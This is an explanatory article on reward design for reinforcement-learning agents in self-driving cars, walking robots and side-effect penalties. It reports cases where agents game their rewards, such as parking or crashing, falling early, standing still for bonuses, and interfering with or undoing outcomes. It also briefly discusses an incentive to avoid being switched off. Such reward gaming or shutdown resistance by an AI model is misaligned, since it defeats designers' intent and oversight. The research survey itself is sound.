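This result depends on the time limit. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at junctions where the car's view was blocked, so a car that stayed put would lose 3 points instead of 1. If everything else stayed the same, the indifference point would fall to about 0.05 km per collision. Driving could then cause more than twice as many crashes and still score as well as staying put, even with the crash penalty unchanged at 10.

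The reward that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) used for driving through a roundabout also subtracted 10 points for a collision. Their car could earn about 49 points a second by driving at 5 metres per second, so the penalty equalled the reward for about a fifth of a second of driving. By the review's estimates, a car that crashed halfway would score 601.5 points, and one that stayed parked would score −50. The penalty would have had to exceed about 660 points just to make a guaranteed crash halfway score lower than staying parked.

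The strictest of the nine designs, for a crowd-driving system called LeTS-Drive, broke even at 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues compared this with drunk teenagers by taking the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplying it by 37, an estimate of how much alcohol above the legal limit raises the risk. The result is roughly 2,000 km per crash, so a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as these teenagers and still break even under the LeTS-Drive reward. For the car at the junction to break even at the teenagers' crash rate, Isele and colleagues would have had to raise their crash penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

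The comparison is rough. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, and a kilometre made up entirely of junctions is more dangerous than an ordinary one. One of the nine designs was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. The calculations also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. But these problems would have to be very large to account for a 2,000-fold difference.

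Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that designers don't have to invent exchange rates between them. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million for use in decisions about small risks of death. If a trip is worth $20 to the passenger, a car that counts only these two amounts should stay parked when the chance of a fatal crash is above about 1 in 580,000. Other outcomes are harder to price, such as breaking a traffic law, which can lead to a fine, lost time or prison.

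### The car that stays parked

A very large crash penalty can prevent a car from learning to drive. With the penalty of 10,000 in the example above, a car that crashes on 30% of its trips early in training has an expected return of −2,930 per trip. It does best by staying parked, so it gets no practice at driving.

*DriveMind* (2025) reports this kind of failure in the older methods it uses for comparison. With a reward that only penalised collisions, the best strategy was often to stay still, and with another purely negative reward the car learned to drive at close to zero speed. *DriveMind* attributes both failures to the lack of any reward for driving. A third reward had positive terms but large safety penalties, and the car drove comfortably but often too cautiously.

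Knox and colleagues accept that this is a problem but don't think it justifies a small penalty for a crash. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the car improves. In the example, a car that crashes on 30% of its trips still gains by driving if the penalty is below about 233. At a crash rate of 5% the limit is 1,900, and at 1% it is 9,900. The designer could therefore raise the penalty to 10,000 once the crash rate fell just below 1%. If the crash rate never fell that far, the car would end up parked, which is the right result if 10,000 is the right penalty. Knox and colleagues didn't test this method and left it to later work.

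### A penalty for changing lanes

Some of the shaping rewards in the 19 papers encouraged the car to keep to the middle of its lane, steer straight or stay in the same lane. These habits usually go with good driving, but Knox and colleagues point out that even a small penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian or another driver who is behaving unpredictably.

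A highway design by Min, Kim and Huh (2019) subtracts 0.25 points for a lane change and 10 for a collision, and awards up to 1 point per time step for speed. Near the end of the route, few speed points remain, so a lane change raises the car's expected score only if it cuts the risk of a crash by more than 2.5 percentage points. Halfway along a one-kilometre route, a reduction of 0.04 percentage points is enough, because a crash would also lose the car about 675 speed points on the second half, assuming 30 time steps a second. The incentive to avoid danger therefore weakens as the car nears its destination. The design also awards 0.5 points for overtaking, so the car gains points by changing lanes to pass another vehicle but loses points by changing lanes to keep clear of one.

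A penalty for using fuel might also discourage the car from accelerating out of danger. But fuel costs money, so the penalty can be given a correct weight. At that weight it would hardly affect the number of crashes, because avoiding a crash is worth far more than the fuel. A lane change does little harm in itself, so there is no obvious correct weight for a penalty on lane changes.

### Tuning the reward by trial and error

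The eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues all worked in much the same way. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained a car, watched how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues object that the reward should define the task, so changing it to help a particular learning program means changing the problem to suit the solution. The finished reward may also work only with the program, length of training and roads that the designer used. They accept using trial and error to design shaping rewards that are kept separate from the real aim, or when watching the car changes the designer's view of what counts as good driving.

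Experiments support their worry about overfitting. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as much time as possible fed, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. They trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

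They then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for the same task. In 16 cases, the optimal policy under the final reward was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The optimal policy under this reward was to stay at the water and keep drinking, although the numbers look sensible as a ranking. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each state was, much as the owner of the kitchen robot compared 3 points with 10. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

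Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had already proposed a way to work with such imperfect rewards in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their program treats the designer's reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and plans cautiously in new ones. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, since many of the participants' rewards worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones.

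Still, designers have good reasons to use trial and error. As with the bicycle, a reward for the real aim alone may come too rarely to learn from, and nobody can foresee everything a reward will encourage. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suggest trial and error may be why, since a designer who saw one would have changed the reward. But trial and error only fixes faults that show up in testing. A short test will reveal that a car doesn't move, but a few hundred kilometres of driving are unlikely to show whether it crashes once in 2,000 km or once in 20,000.

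### Driving rewards since the review

More recent designs have some of the same faults. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises rewards that add up conflicting objectives and ignore the driving situation, and it calls for a standard way to validate them. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among other terms, a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also earn.

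The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving. It subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. If only these terms count and a parked car scores 0, driving scores higher on average than staying parked as long as fewer than about 71% of trips end in a collision with a vehicle. For collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, the limit is 62.5%. Any points for progress before the crash would raise both limits. If the car has to either hit another vehicle or leave the road, it loses 5 fewer points by hitting the vehicle.

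Other researchers have tried to avoid long sums of weighted terms. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, a well-known driving program for CARLA whose reward includes points for matching a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collects these points. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and the car sometimes learned to wait through the green for the next red. When Jaeger and colleagues increased the number of samples in each training update from 256 to 1,024, the car got stuck for a time not driving at all on many routes, and its driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100.

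Their own reward gives points only for the share of the route completed, up to 100 in total. Lesser faults such as speeding multiply the points for progress by a factor below 1. A collision or running a red light ends the episode and subtracts 1 more point. Waiting at a light earns nothing. An agent trained with this reward and the larger updates scored 38, and 64 with 30 times as much training data. The original Roach scored 22, and a rule-based program with inside information about the test scenarios scored 73. Much of the improvement therefore came from the extra data, which the simpler reward made it possible to use.

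The new reward would still fail the second of the eight checks, since a crash halfway earns about 49 points and staying parked earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep the crash penalty small on purpose, so that a beginner doesn't lose points by starting to drive. They also argue that the reward has the right optimal policy, which is to complete every route without an infraction. But a car that can't avoid every crash still has to trade progress against risk, and the reward determines how much risk is worth taking. A crash mainly loses the car the points for the rest of the route, so it loses about 100 points by crashing at the start and little more than 1 by crashing at the end.

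*Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the crash penalty to keep the car from being too cautious. A crash ends the episode, so the car loses whatever reward it would have earned afterwards. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores 3.2 seconds of driving at a time. If the car hits something or goes more than half a metre off the road, its whole score for that stretch is −5, so it loses any points it earned in the seconds before the crash. In the designs that favoured crashing, the car kept its points from the first half of the trip, and they outweighed the penalty.

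Another approach is to train with many different reward weights. In Gigaflow, a system in which simulated cars learn by driving among one another, each car receives its own randomly chosen weights as an input. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) follows this method. A car earns 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint and loses C(1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a car with C = 0.8 loses more in a collision than it earns from six waypoints, while a car with C = 0.1 loses less than it earns from one, so the traffic includes both careful and reckless drivers.

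This variety may help a car cope with unfamiliar traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that cars trained only among copies of themselves did not learn to handle traffic controlled by a standard car-following model, even after 100 billion steps. The gap was larger with a complex reward than a simple one. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains cars with random reward weights, then fixes the weights at a "careful-driver" setting when the cars are in use. Engineers still have to choose the penalty for a crash, but they can change it without retraining the car.

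Language models can now do much of the trial and error in designing rewards. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write rewards for a racing game from a text description. A second model that can interpret images compared the resulting driving, and people gave feedback. The method produced cars competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing program. Peter Stone worked on this paper, the Knox review and the experiments on trial and error.

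*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots. It reports that rewards written by language models typically do far better than those written by people, and that later rounds of revision mostly adjust the weights. However, one simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

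## Walking robots and the sum of many penalties

Engineers usually train a walking robot in simulation. A few terms of its reward give points for following a command, such as "forward at 1 metre per second", and many more each subtract points for a particular fault in its movement, such as stamping or dragging a foot. Early in training, the penalties can add up to more than the points the robot gets for walking. It then loses the fewest points by falling over at once, because a fall ends the episode.

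### A reward with 23 terms

In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a single policy to control 50 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. Their reward has four terms that add points and 19 that subtract them. Bohlinger and Peters multiply each term's weight by the length of a time step, so the weights work as points per second. The table describes 16 of the terms.

| Term | What it measures | Weight | Fault it discourages |
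|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Closeness to the commanded speed and direction, from 0 to 1 | +2.0 | Ignoring the command |
| Turning | Closeness to the commanded turning speed, from 0 to 1 | +1.0 | Veering off course |
| Staying up (two terms) | 1 at every step until the episode ends | +0.05 each | Falling early |
| Body tilt | Squared roll and pitch angles | −10 | Leaning |
| Body height | Squared distance from normal height | −30 | Crouching |
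| Vertical speed | Squared speed up or down | −2.0 | Bouncing |
| Torque | Average squared motor torque | −0.0004 | Straining the motors |
| Jerky commands | Average squared change in the motor commands since the last step | −3.0 | Shaking |
| Posture | Average squared distance of the joints from their normal angles | −20 | Odd poses |
| Joint limits | Average angle beyond the permitted range | −40 | Overextended joints |
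| Self-collision | Number of collisions between body parts | −2.0 | Legs hitting each other |
| Air time | How far a landing foot's swing fell short of a set time | −3.0 | Shuffling |
| Paired feet | Left and right foot both off the ground | −1.0 | Hopping |
| Foot slip | Squared speed of a foot along the ground | −0.1 | Sliding |
| Foot landing | Squared downward speed of a foot | −0.2 | Stamping |

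The other seven penalise similar things, such as sudden joint movements and the power the motors use.

Other papers explain what similar terms are for. *FT-WBC* (2026) penalises fast rolling and pitching to stop the body from rocking, and also penalises low foot swings. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) penalises jerky movement, reaching the motors' physical limits and a gait in which the feet leave the ground together. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion*, group their penalties for stomping, slipping, jumping and tilting under "style" because they are meant to make the movement look natural.

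The weights are hard to compare directly because each one multiplies a quantity with its own unit. Height has a weight of 30 and speed a weight of 2, but a robot that crouches 10 centimetres too low loses only 0.3 points a second. The robot loses 0.1 points a second for leaning by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and 0.16 for a torque of 20 newton-metres at every joint. When commanded to walk at 1 metre per second, it receives 1.7 points a second for walking at 0.8 metres per second, 0.7 for walking at 0.5 and 0.04 for standing still.

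An untrained robot would lose far more. Bohlinger and Peters start training with random variation in every motor command, with a standard deviation of 1. The squared difference between two successive commands then averages about 2, so at full weight the penalty for jerky commands alone would subtract about 6 points a second, while following the walking command perfectly earns only 3.

### When a fall saves points

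Suppose an untrained robot loses 0.2 points per step when all the terms are added up. If it stays on its feet for an episode of 1,000 steps, it loses 200 points. If it falls at step 10, it loses 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the losses are about 20 points and 1.9, so the robot still loses far fewer points by falling early. The kitchen robot had the same incentive when it went to its dock and left the plates in the sink.

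A robot that already walks well and earns 1 point per step misses out on nearly 1,000 points if it falls early. Falling over is therefore not the optimal policy, but training starts with a robot that cannot yet walk well, and it may never learn to.

Bohlinger and Peters avoid this trap in two ways. They begin with only the points for speed and turning, and phase in the other terms as the robot improves. They also replace any negative total with zero:

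reward = max(tracking + first bonus − penalties, 0) + second bonus

Falling then never saves the robot points. But a robot whose total is −1 receives the same zero as one whose total is −10, so moving a little more smoothly earns it nothing unless the total rises above zero. The penalties can also cancel the first bonus for staying up. The second bonus is outside the clipped sum, so even a robot that moves very badly earns a little by staying on its feet. At 0.05 points a second, this bonus is too small to outweigh the 3 points for following the command.

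### A bonus for staying up

A larger bonus can become the robot's main source of points. Mania, Guy and Recht describe an example in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018). In Humanoid, a standard simulated test of walking, the robot receives 5 points for every time step until it falls. Standing still for 1,000 time steps earns it nearly 5,000 points, and falling forward at the very end raises the total above 5,000. Earlier studies had used 2,500 or 5,280 as the threshold for success. Mania, Guy and Recht thought that reaching these scores was weak evidence of walking, and used 6,000 instead.

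Mania, Guy and Recht's learning method, which tries random changes to a policy and moves towards the ones that score better, found policies that made the robot stand still for the whole episode. To discover walking, a robot has to try movements that often make it fall, and when it falls early it loses the rest of the bonus. An attempt that ends at step 200 has to earn 20 points per step on top of the bonus to match standing still. The researchers removed the bonus during training and put it back when they scored the finished policies.

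Removing the bonus doesn't always help. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) used a different learning method to compare bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for a simulated two-legged walker, and left the bonus out of the final scores. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced but never stepped forward, and with no bonus it learned only to fall forward. A bonus of 1 worked much better than either. The paper also found that the walker was more likely to learn only to stand when its policy chose target angles for the joints instead of forces, because it could then hold a standing pose by giving the same output at every step.

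### A penalty for falling

The designer can instead subtract points for the fall itself. For the example robot, which loses 0.2 points per step, the penalty must exceed 198 points without discounting, or about 20 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Published penalties for falling differ widely. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, subtract 200 points when a humanoid falls and nothing extra when a four-legged robot does. One of the humanoids can earn 2 points per step for following the command, so the penalty cancels the points from 100 steps, or two seconds, of perfect walking. The robots in He and colleagues' study also lose 200 points, but they can earn 8 points per step, so the penalty cancels only 25 steps. *MPC-Injection* (2026) subtracts 10 points from a four-legged robot that can earn 12.5 in a single step at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second. A small penalty may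 be enough for a robot that already earns points, since it also loses all its later rewards when it falls.

The more reward a robot loses by falling, the less it gains by attempting a difficult crossing. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained from scratch tended to stop in front of stepping stones and balance beams. Their reward has no separate penalty for falling, but a bad fall ends the episode, and a robot that stands upright and faces the right way can collect 3.1 points per step without moving. Walking at the commanded speed adds at most 2 more. If we ignore the penalties and the time the crossing takes, attempting it has a higher expected reward than standing still only if the chance of a fall is below about 39%.

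Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 1.5 points per step whenever the robot's forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. By the same rough calculation, this raises the acceptable risk to about 53%. The robot can also slow down on difficult ground without losing the bonus. Other teams had encouraged robots to move forward by rewarding them for reaching a position, but this robot cannot track its position. Using the finished policy, a real humanoid 90 centimetres tall crossed a narrow plank and stepping stones and climbed a staircase.

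*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a reward meant to keep the penalties from competing with the task. The robot received its reward for reaching a target only at the end of the episode, while the penalties continued throughout and were larger when it walked. Because of discounting, a late penalty reduced the total reward less than an early one, so the robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target.

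### Setting a limit instead of a weight

With all these repairs, the designer still has to decide how many points a fall is worth. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer sets a limit instead. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for each fall, and chooses the amount d to allow. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest expected return R(π) among those whose expected total cost C(π) is within the limit:

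maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A common method turns the limit back into a penalty, but one whose weight changes during training. The weight is called a *Lagrange multiplier* and written λ (lambda):

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that would be best under an ordinary reward with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. After each round of training, the program updates the weight:

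λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. Suppose the designer allows 0.05 falls per episode, the robot falls in 45% of episodes, and η is 10. The penalty for a fall then rises by 4 points each round. If the robot later falls in only 1% of episodes, the penalty drops by 0.4 points each round, so the robot can take more risks again if they earn points. The designer sets a limit on falls instead of guessing the penalty, and a limit of one fall in 20 episodes is easier to judge than a penalty of 20 points.

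But the penalty takes time to grow. If the robot in the example starts with λ at zero and changes its behaviour only when the penalty for a fall reaches 20 points, it keeps falling at the old rate for five rounds. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, suggest that this delay may be a reason robots trained this way still break their limits while learning.

A limit on average cost also guarantees little about any single episode. A robot that stays level for 95 steps out of 100 and lies on its side for the other five has an average tilt of 4.5 degrees, which satisfies a limit of 5 degrees. If the program discounts costs in the same way as rewards, late accidents add little to the total. At a discount factor of 0.99, a fall at step 500 adds less than 0.01, while a fall at the first step adds 1. The average also covers only the conditions in training, so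 the robot may fall more often on ground missing from the simulator.

### Weights that change with every step

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong designed a method called ROGER to react faster. It recalculates the weights at every step from how close the robot is to its limits. In their main test, the robot earned points for forward speed and lost points for roll (tilting sideways) and pitch (tilting forwards or backwards), with a limit of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, on each. ROGER first calculates

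Δ = (roll/0.2)² + (pitch/0.2)²

and caps the result at 1. The weight on speed is 1 − Δ, and the two penalties share a total weight of Δ in proportion to their parts of the sum. At a roll of 0.1 radians and no pitch, speed has a weight of 0.75 and roll a weight of 0.25. At 0.2 radians, speed has no weight at all, so the robot can't make up for tilting by going faster. The tilt in the formula is a cautious estimate that allows for three standard deviations of random variation.

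They compared ROGER with other methods on a simulated 60-kilogram four-legged robot, with 500 training episodes per run and more than ten runs per method. One of the other methods was CRPO, a constrained method that trains on the penalties instead of the main reward whenever a cost exceeds its limit by more than a set tolerance.

| Method | Steps beyond the tilt limit during training | Final speed |
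|---|---|---|
| Speed reward alone | Estimated probability 0.85 | About 0.6 m/s |
| Fixed penalty | 3 in 25,000 | About 0.3 m/s |
| CRPO | 0 in 25,000 | About 0.3 m/s |
| ROGER | 1 in 50,000 | 0.6 m/s |

With the speed reward alone, the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees. An early version of the Lagrange method did much better, with an estimated violation probability of 0.02, but still allowed tilts of about 20 degrees. ROGER was as fast as the robot with no penalties. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong report its advantage over the fixed penalty and CRPO as 50%, although it seems to have been twice as fast, judging by the rounded speeds.

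The fixed penalty was nearly as safe as the adaptive methods, but the researchers had searched through several settings to find a good one. CRPO's perfect record also depends on the set-up. The researchers cite an earlier study in which a four-legged robot trained with CRPO broke its limits about 960 times in 1,000 episodes. ROGER needs the robot's tilt to change gradually so that it can adjust the weights in time. On a simulated one-legged hopper, which loses its balance easily, ROGER kept the average costs within their limits but could not rule out falls.

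A real 60-kilogram robot also learned to walk from scratch using ROGER. It completed five trials of about an hour each without falling and reached 0.3 metres per second after about 40 minutes. It learned to take short, low steps, which kept it stable while it was still trying random variations.

### Blocking unsafe actions during training

Penalties discourage an unsafe action only after the robot has tried it. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) also uses a safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions before the simulated robot carries them out. The filter uses a *control barrier function*, a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For an obstacle, h is the gap between the robot and the obstacle. The robot may approach no faster than αh, where α is a constant. With α at 1 per second, a robot half a metre away may approach at up to 0.5 metres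 per second, and a robot about to touch the obstacle may not approach at all.

If the policy proposes a velocity that breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the nearest velocity that satisfies it. The robot still receives a penalty based on the velocity it proposed, even though the filter prevented the collision. If it proposes 1 metre per second at a distance of half a metre, the weights from the navigation test give a penalty of about 113 points, while progress towards the goal earns at most 20 points per step.

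In that test, a simulated agent had to cross a flat area without hitting obstacles or walls. Yang and colleagues trained four versions and measured how often each reached its goal in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | — | 91.9% |
| Neither | — | 51.4% |

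Once the filter was removed, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than an agent trained with no protection. It had never been penalized for proposing a collision, so it had no reason to learn to avoid one. Most of the benefit that remained without the filter came from the penalty, since adding the filter to the penalty during training raised success by less than 1 percentage point. The filter made more difference when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agent's motion. With the filter removed, the success rate was then 91.7% for the agent trained with both and 87.6% for the one trained with only the penalty. The filter also sped up training and prevented collisions during it.

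They then trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and climbed stairs indoors and outdoors. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, while a policy trained without the method made it catch its feet and stumble. They had also changed the reward for lifting the feet and added a penalty for the force on a swinging foot, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the filter. The mathematical guarantee covers filtered actions in a simplified model of the robot, so it doesn't apply once the filter is removed.

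### The case for tuning by hand

Fixed, hand-tuned sums of reward terms have produced many robots that walk well. One team, He and colleagues, used 14 terms for a four-legged robot and 16 for a humanoid. In simulation, both robots always completed an obstacle course they had not trained on. The real robots crossed gaps, stepping stones and beams 19 centimetres wide, and recovered when they slipped.

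These rewards can also be less fragile than Booth and colleagues' experiments on trial and error might suggest. Sabatini and colleagues used rewards that engineers had designed for one learning algorithm, unchanged, with a second algorithm. The second matched or beat the first on all seven robots tested. Bohlinger and Peters used one set of weights for all 50 of their robots, averaging the joint and foot terms so that a robot with more joints did not receive larger penalties.

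Trial and error probably suits walking better than driving because the mistakes show up sooner. Sabatini and colleagues trained 8,192 simulated robots at once. A designer who watches a few of them can soon see if they are standing still or shuffling.

Tuning is still slow. He and colleagues report that training can take several days. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite a design with 16 terms and 11 different values to choose, and an estimate that adjusting one value can take four more training runs. Sabatini and colleagues also found that high rewards on the Unitree G1 did not always go with natural movement, even though its reward already had separate penalties for sliding feet, leaning and holding the hips, arms, fingers and torso away from their normal positions.

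## Robots penalised for side effects

Each penalty for a walking robot deals with a fault its designers already know about, such as a dragging foot, but a robot working in an office can do damage its designers didn't think to penalise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because going around takes longer and knocking over the vase doesn't reduce the reward.

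A designer can subtract points if a robot breaks a vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or scrape a wall, and nobody can list every possible kind of damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore discuss a single penalty for changing the environment. They expect unplanned changes to be bad on average, since how people have left a room may reflect what they want.

### One price for all damage

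Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write such a penalty as

total reward = r − β · d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world and s′ is a *baseline* state to compare it with. The deviation d measures how far apart the two states are, and the weight β sets how many points the agent loses for a given deviation.

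The goal is a robot that walks around a vase but still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette. A constraint against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however large its reward, while a penalty lets a large enough reward outweigh the damage. Suppose the robot loses 2 points in time by walking around the vase and earns 50 for the omelette, and breaking either the vase or the eggs is a deviation of 0.1, penalised once. If the penalty weight β is below 20, the robot loses less than 2 points by breaking the vase, so it breaks it. If β is above 500, the penalty for breaking the eggs exceeds the reward for the omelette, so the robot won't cook. With any weight between 20 and 500, the robot avoids the vase and makes the omelette.

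That range can disappear. If avoiding another vase requires a 10-point detour, β must be above 100. If the owner also wants a fried egg worth 5 points, β must be below 50. No weight then both protects the second vase and gets the egg fried, unless the designer finds a measure of deviation that treats vases and eggs differently.

### The starting state as baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the robot starts work. The robot then loses points for every change since that moment, including changes people make, so it can score higher by preventing those changes.

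Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated sushi restaurant on a small grid. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it at the end of the belt. The robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it needs the same number of moves whether it leaves the dish alone or pushes it off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world cannot return to its starting state. With two of the three measures of deviation they tried, the penalised robot learned to push the dish off the belt, a behaviour they call *interference*. A robot with no penalty usually left the sushi alone.

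In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) found the same problem in a larger test. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Green patterns earn nothing, but the test measures how badly the agent disturbs them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

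Wainwright and Eckersley subtracted points for each cell that differed from its starting state. In levels with spawners where the task was to remove red cells, a penalty weight of 0.5 reduced the damage to green patterns from 28% of the maximum to 23%, but disturbance of the yellow patterns rose from 9%, about what chance produces, to 91%. The agent was destroying new yellow cells to bring the grid closer to its starting state.

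### What would have happened anyway

The designer can instead compare the world with how it would look if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that imagined world too, so the robot no longer gains by interfering. All the penalties with this *inaction baseline* did well in the sushi restaurant.

A second conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it lasts. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step of this deviation in an episode of 20 steps. If it rescues the vase on the first step and then leaves it alone, it ends with about 30 points. It scores higher by putting the vase back on the belt, because it then loses only a few points before the vase breaks and keeps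 nearly all of the 50.

Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*, and their robot learned to do it under most of the penalties that used this baseline. The exceptions were mainly measures that ignored reversible changes. The robot could always put the vase back, so those measures added no penalty for taking it off.

### Comparing one step at a time

The *stepwise inaction baseline* removes the incentive for offsetting. After each action, the program compares the world with how it would be if the robot had done nothing on that step alone. The robot loses 1 point once, for taking the vase off the belt. On the next step, the vase would stay intact if the robot did nothing, so the baseline now includes an intact vase. The robot ends with 49 points and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

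In this simple form, the baseline misses damage that comes later. If a robot places a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact when that step ends. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing on the latest step, so the robot gets no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues correct this by predicting what would follow from the actual state and from the baseline state if the robot then stayed idle, and comparing the two outcomes. This requires a good model of the world, and their experiments used a perfect one.

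Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A self-driving car on a winding road crashes if it stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if doing nothing is the baseline, the car would receive no penalty for spilling a passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it too. Wainwright and Eckersley add that, by this measure, the least disruptive choice may be to stop steering. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline for a car, but the designer would need to find a similar safe default for every other task.

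### Relative reachability

The designer also has to decide how to measure deviation. One simple measure is whether the robot could still return the world to the baseline state. This measure gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since neither can be undone.

This measure failed in a level where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the robot pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. It can instead push the box to the side, which takes two more moves and loses 1 point for each. The robot can push the box back from there, but it ends up on the other side of the box, so neither route lets it return to the exact starting state. Both routes received the maximum penalty, so the robot took the shorter one.

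Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which measures how many possible states the robot has put out of reach:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all N states x of the world. R(s, x) is the *reachability* of x from s, which is 0 if the robot can never get there. Otherwise it is a discount factor raised to the number of steps in the quickest route, so with a factor of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. The "max" means that only losses of reachability count.

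Suppose the level has 100 states, distance doesn't matter, and the robot could reach all of them before it touched the box. If 20 states remain reachable with the box in the corner and 90 with the box at the side, the deviations are 0.8 and 0.1. The detour reduces the robot's reward by 2 points, so a robot that is penalised only once will take the detour if β is above 2/0.7, or about 2.9.

With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability produced nearly the best possible behaviour in the sushi, vase and box levels. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each level, and kept the weight that did best on a hidden score that included safety. A designer who already had such a score could use it as the reward. Relative reachability also compares every state with every other, so a world with only a thousand states requires a million comparisons.

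### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) expect designers to get the reward wrong and correct it later. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place wastes some time, but if it breaks an expensive machine, correcting the reward won't repair the damage. They therefore want the robot to keep its ability to pursue other goals, hoping this also preserves its ability to pursue the right one.

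Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the program a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the program learns Q-values, the returns the robot could get if that were its reward. The robot then receives

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight on the penalty. The penalty grows with the change the action makes to what the robot could achieve. Suppose the robot could earn 10, 6 and 4 points on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and 5, 6 and 1 after breaking a machine. The changes add up to 8, and the total after doing nothing is 20, so at λ = 0.67 the robot loses 0.67 × 8/20, or about 0.27 points.

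The penalty counts gains as well as losses, partly so that the robot has less reason to avoid being switched off. Krakovna and colleagues note that this can also discourage improvements people would welcome.

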